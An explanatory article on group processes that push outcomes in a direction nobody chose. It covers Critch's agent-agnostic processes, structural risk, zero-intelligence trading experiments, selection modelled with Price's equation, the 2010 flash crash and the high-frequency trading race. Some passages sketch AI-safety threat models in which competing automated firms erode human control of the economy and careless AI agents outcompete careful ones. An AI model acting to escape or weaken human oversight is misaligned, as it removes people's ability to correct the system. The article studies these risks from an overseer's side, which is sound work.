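# Oversight of optimization pressures that no single actor intends or controls

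## What is an optimization pressure that nobody controls?

An emergent optimization pressure is a tendency of a group process to move outcomes in one direction, though no participant chose that direction or can stop it alone. Traders who try to profit from price differences end up closing them. Companies that fear falling behind a rival drop precautions they would rather keep. Social scientists and historians have long studied how such outcomes arise. AI safety researchers took up the subject more recently, because AI systems have begun to trade, set prices and negotiate, and because the companies that build them compete hard with one another.

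In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted and wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. The people in front pick the route and the others follow, but the group still arrives even if the people in front change along the way. An agent-agnostic process is one that, like this walk, keeps its course when participants drop out, swap places or change roles. Critch notes that it is sometimes easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by talking only that person out of it.

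The walk has three features that recur in markets and races. It has a consistent direction, it recovers after a disturbance, and its participants are replaceable, since somebody else can take over a role with little effect on where things end up. The walk is an easy case in one respect, because the walkers picked the restaurant. In a price war or a race, nobody needs to have chosen the outcome, so an overseer has no plan to examine or planner to persuade.

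### Optimization without an optimizer

Alex Flint (2020) argued in *The ground of optimization* that optimization can happen without anyone doing the optimizing. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, the "basin of attraction", and that still does so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone knocks it sideways. Billiard balls in motion are not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

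One of Flint's cases is a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The program looks for the lowest point of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves its estimate x a small way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

When the estimate starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the estimate rises slowly toward 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope there is 84, so the estimate falls and the program still ends at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were overwritten like this. But if someone overwrites the estimate with −3, the program settles at −1.414, the function's other low point. A push has a lasting effect only if it moves the system into a different basin, which matters to anyone who hopes to stop a process by pushing on it.

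Flint proposes asking whether a whole system tends toward some outcome, rather than looking for an optimizer within it. His example is a tree, which has no clear counterpart to the division between a program and the number it optimizes. A tree keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch, and can sprout a new trunk if it is cut at the base, yet no part of it optimizes the rest. DNA is a poor candidate because it is in every cell and does nothing without the cell's machinery.

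The same question works for a market. Trading tends to bring two prices close together from many different starting gaps. News reopens the gap and trading closes it again, although no trader has a small gap as a goal. The definition fits less well for pressures that have a direction but no end point, such as pressure to produce faster. Flint allows for this in the case of a person earning money, where the bank balance has no upper limit and the target is a gradient. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the theory of what agents are, the field has yet to accept any formal definition of an optimizing system. Flint's definition is useful here because an overseer can sometimes test whether a process meets it by watching whether the process returns to its course after a disturbance.

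When no agent steers a group, its direction needs another explanation. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in an online comment that roles explain more than particular agents do. For example, a seller whose rival has just cut prices can follow or lose customers, and a new manager in the same position would face the same choice. Gilbert would therefore examine the structure of the market before any one firm: whether monopolies exist, where regulation fits in, whether industry is likely to capture its regulators, and whether there are unions.

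### Conspiracies, accidents and bad machines

When one participant in an emergent pressure is removed, another fills the gap, so the pressure continues. In a conspiracy, an accident or a single AI system with bad goals, removing the culprit should stop the harm. An investigator can find the agreement between conspirators and break it up, an accident has a faulty part or a careless person behind it, and an AI system's developer can retrain it or, with luck, switch it off.

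*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies AI harms to society first by whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for the technology. It labels harms without such a group "diffusion of responsibility". The other harms have identifiable creators, who misjudged the technology's reach, misjudged its effects, did not care about the harm, or intended it, whether as criminals or as states. Critch and Russell observed that most technical papers on large-scale AI risk had focused on one misaligned system, meaning one whose goals depart from what people want. Fixing that system would not be enough, because AI systems that each serve their own principals faithfully can still conflict when those principals want different things, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

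Real cases mix the categories. Critch imagines two countries that have each set up automatic retaliation against any attack. One country's detection system malfunctions, causing a catastrophic war. The malfunction is an accident, and better sensors would have made it less likely. But a false alarm could start a war only because both countries relied on threats to deter each other, which would have been just as dangerous with other equipment and other officers.

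The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the term "structural risk" for causes of this kind in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They did so because they found that people sorted AI dangers into misuse and accident, and that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. With an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The structural view assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. One of their examples is the European railway system of 1914. The railways worked as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on a war that many of the participants entered for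 defensive reasons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main example is smaller and better documented. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not deny that better engineering might have helped, but they argue that the incentives would have remained.

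Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), describe structural risk as a perspective one can take on almost any risk, rather than a separate category. Asking what share of AI risk is "structural" therefore makes little sense. They also call it essentially the same idea as Critch's, which is nearly right, but Critch puts more weight on what keeps a process running once it has begun. This emphasis distinguishes a price war, which continues from day to day, from an avalanche, which also has a structural cause and a direction but soon ends.

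Critch developed the concept for scenarios in which competition among automated companies causes humans to lose control of the economy. In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that the biggest dangers from AI do come from agents, which makes the structural stories a distraction. Another reader, who admired the post, complained that its scenarios assume that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient option, although big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The first objection is about priorities and doesn't cast doubt on whether such pressures exist. The second is more serious, because it means that nobody can work out the strength of a pressure from its logic alone, and it has to be measured in each industry.

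### How the pressure arises

A few mechanisms do most of the work.

**Arbitrage** means profiting from a difference between two prices, which tends to remove the difference. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne in one port and $220 in another, and shipping costs $5. Traders who buy in the cheaper port push the price up there, and they push it down in the more expensive port by selling there. The trade stays profitable until the gap falls to about $5. A company can similarly profit from a difference between two countries' laws by moving to the country with the laxer law, which gives the stricter country a reason to relax its own.

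In **positive feedback**, a change causes more change in the same direction, whether the change is good or bad. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which employers screen applicants with an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. People it flags cannot find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm, suspect the unemployed and arrest more of them. The algorithm then uses those arrests to make its next predictions.

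**Selection** is change in a population because some variants survive or are copied more than others, and it doesn't require any individual to learn. If users keep the AI models that perform well and drop the others, the surviving models will share whatever traits made them perform well, including traits nobody asked for. Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt.

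A **race** is competition in which each participant gains by moving faster or taking fewer precautions than the rest. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, described AI development as a race in which companies have an incentive to build faster than their competitors, while making the systems safe is costly and difficult. They call slowing down a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but still lose if it slowed down alone.

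None of this requires AI, but AI agents may strengthen all of it. An **AI agent** is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as trading, pricing or negotiating, without a person approving each one. Developers build most current agents on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text. Software is easy to copy, so a market can fill with agents that run on a handful of similar models and may make the same mistakes at the same time. People may also have little control over these agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that meet in open environments, where no single party governs and following shared standards is voluntary. It argues that adaptation there pushes agents toward whatever strategies perform well, with no common agreement to restrain them.

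### What an overseer can do

An overseer is any organization that watches the whole process and can act on it, such as a regulator, an exchange, a platform or a standards body. Its job is to detect, interrupt and redirect pressures.

These pressures are hard to detect because every participant may pass inspection. Hammond and colleagues warn that an AI system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across a network, and they recommend monitoring networks as a whole. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that testing one model in isolation cannot show how several models will miscoordinate, fight or collude.

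Interrupting means halting or slowing the process. The standard device in finance is the circuit breaker, which automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far. A pause gives people time to think, but it does not by itself move the system out of its basin, so the old course may resume when the pause ends.

Redirecting an optimization pressure means changing the rules so that the same self-interest leads to better outcomes. Economists call choosing such rules mechanism design, and Critch regards avoiding unsafe agent-agnostic processes as a mechanism design problem. The work is slow and political. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, shared rules depend on a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations credibly. The work is even harder between countries, because no legitimate authority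 stands above them.

Many of these processes deserve protection. Arbitrage, for example, keeps buyers in one port from paying far more than buyers in another. Critch says that not all agent-agnostic processes are bad, and gives the example of a competitive market in regulatory services, which Clark and Hadfield proposed. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Every car company would have to buy oversight from one of them, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, so each would have a reason to invent better methods of oversight, without any official having to know the best method in advance. Oversight would then have some chance of keeping pace with the technology.

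The direction of that competition depends on what the government can measure. Clark and Hadfield recognized that private regulators might win customers by helping them cheat, and they relied on governments to check results and revoke licenses. Connecticut has since enacted a pilot program of approved private verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, 2026) objects that under such schemes developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers. A lax regulator risks losing its license where officials can count accidents, but it may simply be the cheaper option where the harm is rare or slow to appear.

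## How can a process have a direction without anyone steering it?

Two mechanisms can give a process a direction even if its participants have no aims. Constraint removes some of the moves they could make, so even random behavior drifts one way. Selection changes who takes part. Economists have studied both by imagining or building markets in which everyone acts at random and seeing how much order remains.

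### Random traders

After the 1987 stock market crash, which the press and most investigators blamed on computerized trading, the economist Shyam Sunder started a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the students wanted to pit their programs against one by their teacher, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code. A seller running it asked for a random price between the cost of the goods and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the goods' value to that buyer. The program had no memory and learned nothing. Yet in a market of twelve copies, prices moved toward the $82–86 range where supply met demand, and the traders captured about 99% of the possible gains, as the students had when they traded by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake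 and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

They published the full experiment in 1993 and called the programs "zero-intelligence" traders. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer knew privately what each unit was worth, and each seller knew what it would cost. They traded in a continuous double auction, the format of most big financial exchanges. Traders can post offers at any time, but a new bid must be higher than the best standing bid, and a new asking price must be lower than the lowest standing one. A trade takes place when a bid and an asking price meet. Business students traded in four-minute sessions, while the programs had 30 seconds and drew their prices at random from 1 to 200. The programs differed only in whether they could trade at a loss.

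Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, meaning the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total they could have made. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages, in percent, for five markets with different supply and demand:

| Market | Random, losses allowed | Random, no losses | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
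| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

In the first four markets, the loss-avoiding programs came within about one point of the students' efficiency, and in the fifth the programs did better. In market 4, banning losses doubled efficiency without making any trader smarter.

Banning trades at a loss does not guarantee that a market reaches the largest possible total gain, as a small example from Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, illustrates. Five buyers will pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for one unit each, and five sellers want at least 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The largest possible gain is 15, which requires the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 to trade with the sellers at 1, 3 and 5 while everyone else stays out. But the buyer at 10 could instead trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so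 on down the list. That makes five trades with a gain of 1 each, for a total of 5.

The auction makes that bad pairing unlikely. A buyer who can pay up to 10 bids 5 on average, a buyer who can pay up to 2 bids 1, and only the highest bid counts. The buyers who can pay the most therefore tend to trade early, as do the sellers who will accept the least. Each pair leaves the market after trading, and the range of possible prices narrows. The buyer who can pay 10 and the seller who will accept 1 can trade at any price from 1 to 10. The next pair can trade only between 3 and 8, and the pair after that only between 5 and 6. Trading then stops, because the remaining buyers will pay at most 4 and the remaining sellers want at least 7. The last price matches what a textbook supply and demand diagram would predict, though no trader was looking for it.

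A buyer who should not trade can still get a deal by luck. Even so, in a simple model with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of traders who should not trade, Sunder and Gode calculated that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%. In a 1997 follow-up study, they changed the market's rules to find out which ones mattered. According to Ladley, letting traders refuse losing trades prevented one kind of waste, and repeated rounds of bidding prevented another, in which traders who would both gain from a deal fail to agree. Public offers and priority for the best price helped to keep out the traders who should not trade.

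In 1962, Gary Becker had made a similar argument about shoppers. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) explains how Becker showed that consumers who pick at random from everything their budget allows still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose someone with $120 picks at random among all affordable combinations of bread and one other good. At $2 a loaf, the budget allows at most 60 loaves, and the average choice is a third of that, 20. At $4 a loaf, the maximum is 30 and the average is 10. The shopper ignores the price, but the higher price makes the combinations with the most bread unaffordable.

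### What the random traders cannot do

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) agreed that the auction rules explain much of the efficiency, but disputed the claim about prices. They showed that random traders' average price can be far from the textbook price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probabilities alone are enough to predict this gap. The average comes close only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) recounts that prices do not converge on the textbook level if either curve is flat.

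If every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more goods than buyers want, competition should hold the price at 50. But if sellers choose their asking prices at random between 50 and 200, the average price will be higher. Given enough time, the traders would still capture all the gains from trade, but sellers would keep some that competition should have passed to buyers. Cliff and Bruten found that trading programs came much closer to human results with a simple form of learning, in which they adjusted their profit margins to recent bids and trades.

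Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, go further and reject both of Gode and Sunder's main conclusions. They found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs with simple learning. The random programs' range narrows during each period but returns to its full width when the next one opens.

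Their other objection is that the ban on losses describes how traders behave and is not a market rule. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but not from bidding more than the goods are worth to them, because it doesn't know that value. The table shows how badly markets can perform when traders don't refuse losing trades. This objection seems right, and it narrows what the experiment can prove. Good rules can produce good results if traders merely turn down bad deals, but not whatever the traders are like. That is still far less than economists had usually assumed traders must do.

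Two further experiments help locate the mechanism. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) prevented the narrowing by giving each used opportunity to buy or sell to another trader, so supply and demand never shrank. Prices still converged among people but not among the random programs. Something besides the narrowing must make people's prices converge, and Brewer and colleagues left open what it is. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when random traders cannot keep redrawing their prices, refusing losses is no longer enough for an efficient market, and learning helps a great deal.

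### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximize profits" is no guide to action when every choice has a range of possible outcomes. He held that economists could do without assuming that firms maximize profits, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not make the highest profit possible, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

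Alchian asks the reader to imagine thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might take them for good planners. If the gas stations move to another road, traffic will appear there instead, although no driver has changed route. An economist who knows where the gas is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers. Alchian's theory likewise predicts how the set of surviving firms will change, and it does not require any particular firm to change.

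Survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may be well run, or it may have survived by chance, as those pairs did. These thought experiments show that selection could produce order without foresight, but not how much of the order in real markets comes from selection.

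In 1970 George Price, who worked on the theory of evolution, published a general equation for changes of this kind. Its selection term is:

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

An agent's fitness is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives. The covariance between fitness and the trait is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads.

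Suppose 50 of 100 AI agents are careful (trait 1) and 50 are careless (trait 0). Users prefer the careless ones, perhaps because they are faster, so each careful agent leaves 0.8 copies on average and each careless one leaves 1.2. Average fitness is 1. Fitness times trait is 0.8 for half the agents and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − (1 × 0.5) = −0.1, so the careful share falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Counting the agents gives the same result, 40 careful and 60 careless. The next round leaves 32 careful and 72 careless agents, a careful share of about 0.31. After ten rounds the share is below 0.02, though no agent has changed its behavior.

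Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, notes that the equation uses only covariances and so assumes nothing about causes. In the example, users may not want carelessness, which spreads only because it comes with speed. Harré also applies a two-level version to organizations that use AI, with one term for competition between groups, such as firms, and another for competition within each group. The two terms can have opposite signs. Careless agents may displace careful ones inside every firm while the firms with the most careful agents take customers from the others. Surrounding institutions affect which tendency is stronger.

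### When the push weakens

Both mechanisms depend on competition. A firm with no serious rivals can waste money for decades and still make a profit. In Price's equation, the covariance is zero if all agents leave the same number of copies. Constraint also fails when someone else covers the losses. A bank that expects a government rescue partly resembles the traders in the first column of the table.

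Selection works only when participants enter, leave or multiply, so the rate of turnover matters. Ten rounds of turnover might take ten weeks among software agents and a century among steel companies. If conditions change faster than the population does, selection never moves the population far in any direction.

Poor copying also weakens selection. Price's full equation has another term for differences between originals and their copies. If one copy in five comes out as the opposite type, the careful share after the first round of the example is 0.44 instead of 0.40. It then settles at about 0.37 instead of falling toward zero. Companies that try to imitate a successful rival without knowing why it succeeded are in a similar position.

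A winning strategy may also stop winning once it is common. In a trading tournament held in 1990, the most profitable of 30 programs waited while others negotiated, then took the deal when the bid and asking price were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reports that when researchers let profitable strategies multiply, the waiting program spread at first but did badly once it was in the majority, because too few traders were left to negotiate. Its numbers rose and fell in cycles. Cliff (2021), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, simulated markets in which every trader kept adjusting its strategy to what paid best. The mix of strategies could stay stable for hundreds of thousands of interactions and then change. Pressure can therefore change direction even after a long steady period.

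*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes a weakness in how arbitrage corrects prices. Specialists do most arbitrage with other people's money, and unlike the textbook version, it requires capital and carries risk. Suppose two securities entitle their owners to the same payments, but one costs $100 and the other $90. A fund buys the cheap one and bets against the expensive one. If the gap widens to $20 before it closes, the fund has lost $10 on every pair, although the same trade would now earn twice as much if the gap closed. Its investors see only the loss and may withdraw their money. The fund then has to sell the cheap security and buy back the expensive one, which widens the gap further. Managers who foresee this will bet less from the start. As a result, the pressure to correct prices can be weakest when prices are most wrong.

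### Correcting one participant

Suppose an overseer makes one of the 50 careless agents careful before the first round. After ten rounds, careful agents make up 1.8% of the population instead of 1.7%, so the correction delays their decline by about a tenth of a round. Correcting 25 of the 50 delays it by less than three rounds. If the overseer instead corrects no agents but changes what users reward, so that careless agents leave 0.7 copies while careful ones still leave 0.8, careful agents make up 79% of the population after ten rounds.

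Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes the same point, describing competitive pressure as a control loop that continually eliminates slower ways of producing. Critch still regards work on individual AI systems as valuable and arguably necessary. This view is consistent with the arithmetic, because a correction lasts longer where selection is weak or turnover is slow.

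Overseers cannot always change the rule. The ban on losses raised efficiency more than anything else in Gode and Sunder's markets, but no exchange could enforce it without knowing what the goods were worth to each buyer. An overseer who wants to stop rewarding carelessness has a similar problem if they cannot tell careless agents from careful ones until something goes wrong.

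## What happened when trading algorithms began reacting to one another?

Unlike the random traders in Gode and Sunder's markets, which ignored one another, real trading algorithms respond within thousandths of a second to prices and volumes that other algorithms have just produced. Usually this helps keep prices consistent. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, it helped cause the Dow Jones Industrial Average to fall about 1,000 points in under five minutes, with no news to explain the drop. The index regained nearly all of the loss over the next 15 minutes.

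### The flash crash

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its price is tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and one contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Share prices tend to follow changes in the E-mini's price.

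The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, and the SEC, which regulates the stock market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of who traded what, and it reproduces much of the official narrative. The regulators based part of their account on an early draft of this study, so the two sources are not independent.

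Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and buyers were already becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Its target was 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 had traded, and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 had.

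That rule makes sense when high volume means many willing buyers. But much of the volume in the E-mini came from high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells constantly and holds almost nothing for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. On the day of the crash, they made up more than a quarter of the total volume of over 4.7 million contracts, yet together they never held more than about 4,000. They bought from the fund, then quickly sold, often to one another, so a contract could change hands many times without reaching anyone who meant to keep it. Each resale added to the volume, and under the 9% rule, higher volume made the fund sell faster. According to a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, trading volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

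Arbitrage carried the fall into the stock market. When the E-mini dropped below the value of the shares it represents, arbitrageurs bought it and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that holds all the shares in the index. Arbitrage normally narrows such gaps, and here it did so partly by pushing share prices down.

The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42, ten minutes after the fund began to sell, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The E-mini then lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's owner, CME Group, reported that in about half a second several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%. Those contracts were worth less than $60 million.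 The gap between the best bid and the best asking price, which had been a quarter of a point for most of that hour, jumped to 6.5 points.

At that moment an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, during which the fund's program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, gaining 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

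Some individual shares fell further after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. Falling prices triggered these orders, and with few buyers left, the sales pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 within minutes. At one point someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

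### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report emphasized the sell order and the fragile state of the market when it arrived. It did not name the seller, but journalists and later researchers identified the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company had said, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the E-mini contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. That defense is somewhat weak, since no other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a day that year. Nanex, a data company, raised a better objection, arguing that the fund's program never sold into existing bids and only posted offers for buyers to accept. But two researchers, Menkveld and Yueshen, obtained the fund's trading records and found that about half its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best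 price available.

The public suspected high-frequency traders. In a survey that June, over 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed too much reliance on computers and high-speed trading for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested the suspicion by comparing the day of the crash with the three days before. They measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day for a living, tended to do the opposite, which cushions price moves. As the price collapsed, the high-frequency traders' pattern did not measurably change, but the market makers' pattern did.

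This result doesn't clear the fast traders entirely. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further as they did so. Their ordinary trading can also speed up a price move. On the three normal days, they did about a third of the buying that took up standing offers to sell, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. They were taking the last offers at the lower price before slower traders could. The 2014 draft concludes that this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds in a calm market but worsens the fall in a market that is already falling, and that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". A serious limitation is that the study used records of completed trades, so it could not observe offers that traders withdrew before anyone accepted them.

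A third suspect appeared five years later, in April 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based futures trader, with 22 criminal counts, according to Encyclopedia.pub. They alleged that he had been "spoofing", which means placing large orders without intending them to go through, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. His sell orders were priced some way above the market, where nobody was likely to accept them.

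Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the full list of standing orders, millisecond by millisecond, to see whether sell orders like Sarao's, placed far from the market price, could have moved it. Such orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the allegation. But on the days they sampled, a buildup of distant orders had little or no relationship with what the price did next. They concluded that Sarao's orders probably made no difference, and that he could not have foreseen a crash even if they did. They admit that nobody can rule out that some algorithm was watching those distant orders and left the market because of them.

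Heavy computer traffic does not explain the crash either. Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the crash with August 9, 2011, the exchange's busiest day ever for electronic messages. The market was under similar stress, and the E-mini's price followed a similar path for much of the same hour, but it did not suddenly collapse.

The sell order is the best supported of the three explanations. If the fund had set a minimum price, or sold over several days, the market probably would not have crashed that afternoon. In that sense the trigger depended on one participant, and an overseer could have looked for it.

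The step from a large sale to a crash depended much less on who was trading. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while during the fall long-term investors sold about 34,000 more than other long-term investors bought. Any middlemen with limits of that size would have reached them. Economic theory suggests that such limits exist because standing ready to trade all day costs money, so each firm keeps only enough capacity for an ordinary day, and nobody is responsible for the total. The selling rule would have responded to volume in the same way for any other owner, and any arbitrageur would have had a reason to make trades that spread the fall to shares. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who take up standing orders to slower investors who trade on what they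 think a share is worth. An inspection could not have caught the 16 fast accounts in the real market, because they behaved on May 6 much as they had on May 5.

The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. The usual explanation is the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY started arriving late just as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labeled late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. Traders may have withdrawn because the data looked wrong and returned when they understood why. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the late reports may have been only a symptom of frantic trading.

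Prices also collapsed or jumped suddenly in US Treasury bonds in October 2014 and in exchange-traded funds in August 2015, with different participants involved. These events make it hard to treat the 2010 crash as a freak event, though they do not prove that the same feedback loop was involved each time.

### The race to be first

The crash lasted 36 minutes, but a subtler pressure in the same market operates all day. It comes from the link between the E-mini in Chicago and SPY on the exchanges around New York. Both follow the S&P 500, so their prices move together over an hour or a day, but not over a millisecond, because news of a price change takes time to travel. When the E-mini jumps, the standing offers to sell SPY are briefly too cheap. A trader who accepts one before its owner can cancel it makes an almost certain profit.

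Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the way exchanges handle orders. An exchange processes orders one at a time, in order of arrival, and treats time as continuous. Even if ten firms see the same news at the same instant and react with the same equipment, one order arrives first and takes the profit. A lead of a millionth of a second is therefore enough to win.

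Suppose ten equally fast firms share arbitrage profits of $10 million a year, or $1 million each, and someone offers them a faster cable for $500,000 a year. The first firm to buy it will win nearly every race to trade and take almost all of the $10 million. The other nine must then buy it too or earn next to nothing. Once all ten have the cable, each wins a tenth of the races again and keeps $500,000 after paying for it. They would all be better off if nobody had bought the cable, but a firm that gave it up alone would lose nearly all its remaining profit. The same thing happens when a still faster connection becomes available.

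Budish and colleagues looked for this pattern in trading data from 2005 to 2011. According to a Richmond Fed summary of their work, the typical arbitrage opportunity between the E-mini and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but its profitability stayed about the same. Competition had made arbitrageurs faster without shrinking the reward, because speed determines who collects the profit, while the amount depends on how often and how far prices jump. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

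The money comes first from whoever posted the offer that became too cheap. Being fast gives that firm only limited protection. If ten equally fast firms are watching and one of them posted the offer, it tries to cancel while the other nine try to accept, so it loses nine times out of ten, whereas a slow firm loses every time. To cover these losses, firms that post offers leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay a little more whenever they trade.

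### Counting the races

For years nobody could measure this effect across a whole market, because the usual records contain only successful orders. They show who bought the cheap shares but not who tried a moment too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this problem with data that Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain. The data contained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. It covered the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in total.

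The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, on the same side of the market and at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded while another failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

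Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those companies, or 44% if attempts up to three milliseconds apart count as a race. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money when measured a second later. But spread over all trading outside races, the profits amounted to a charge of about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

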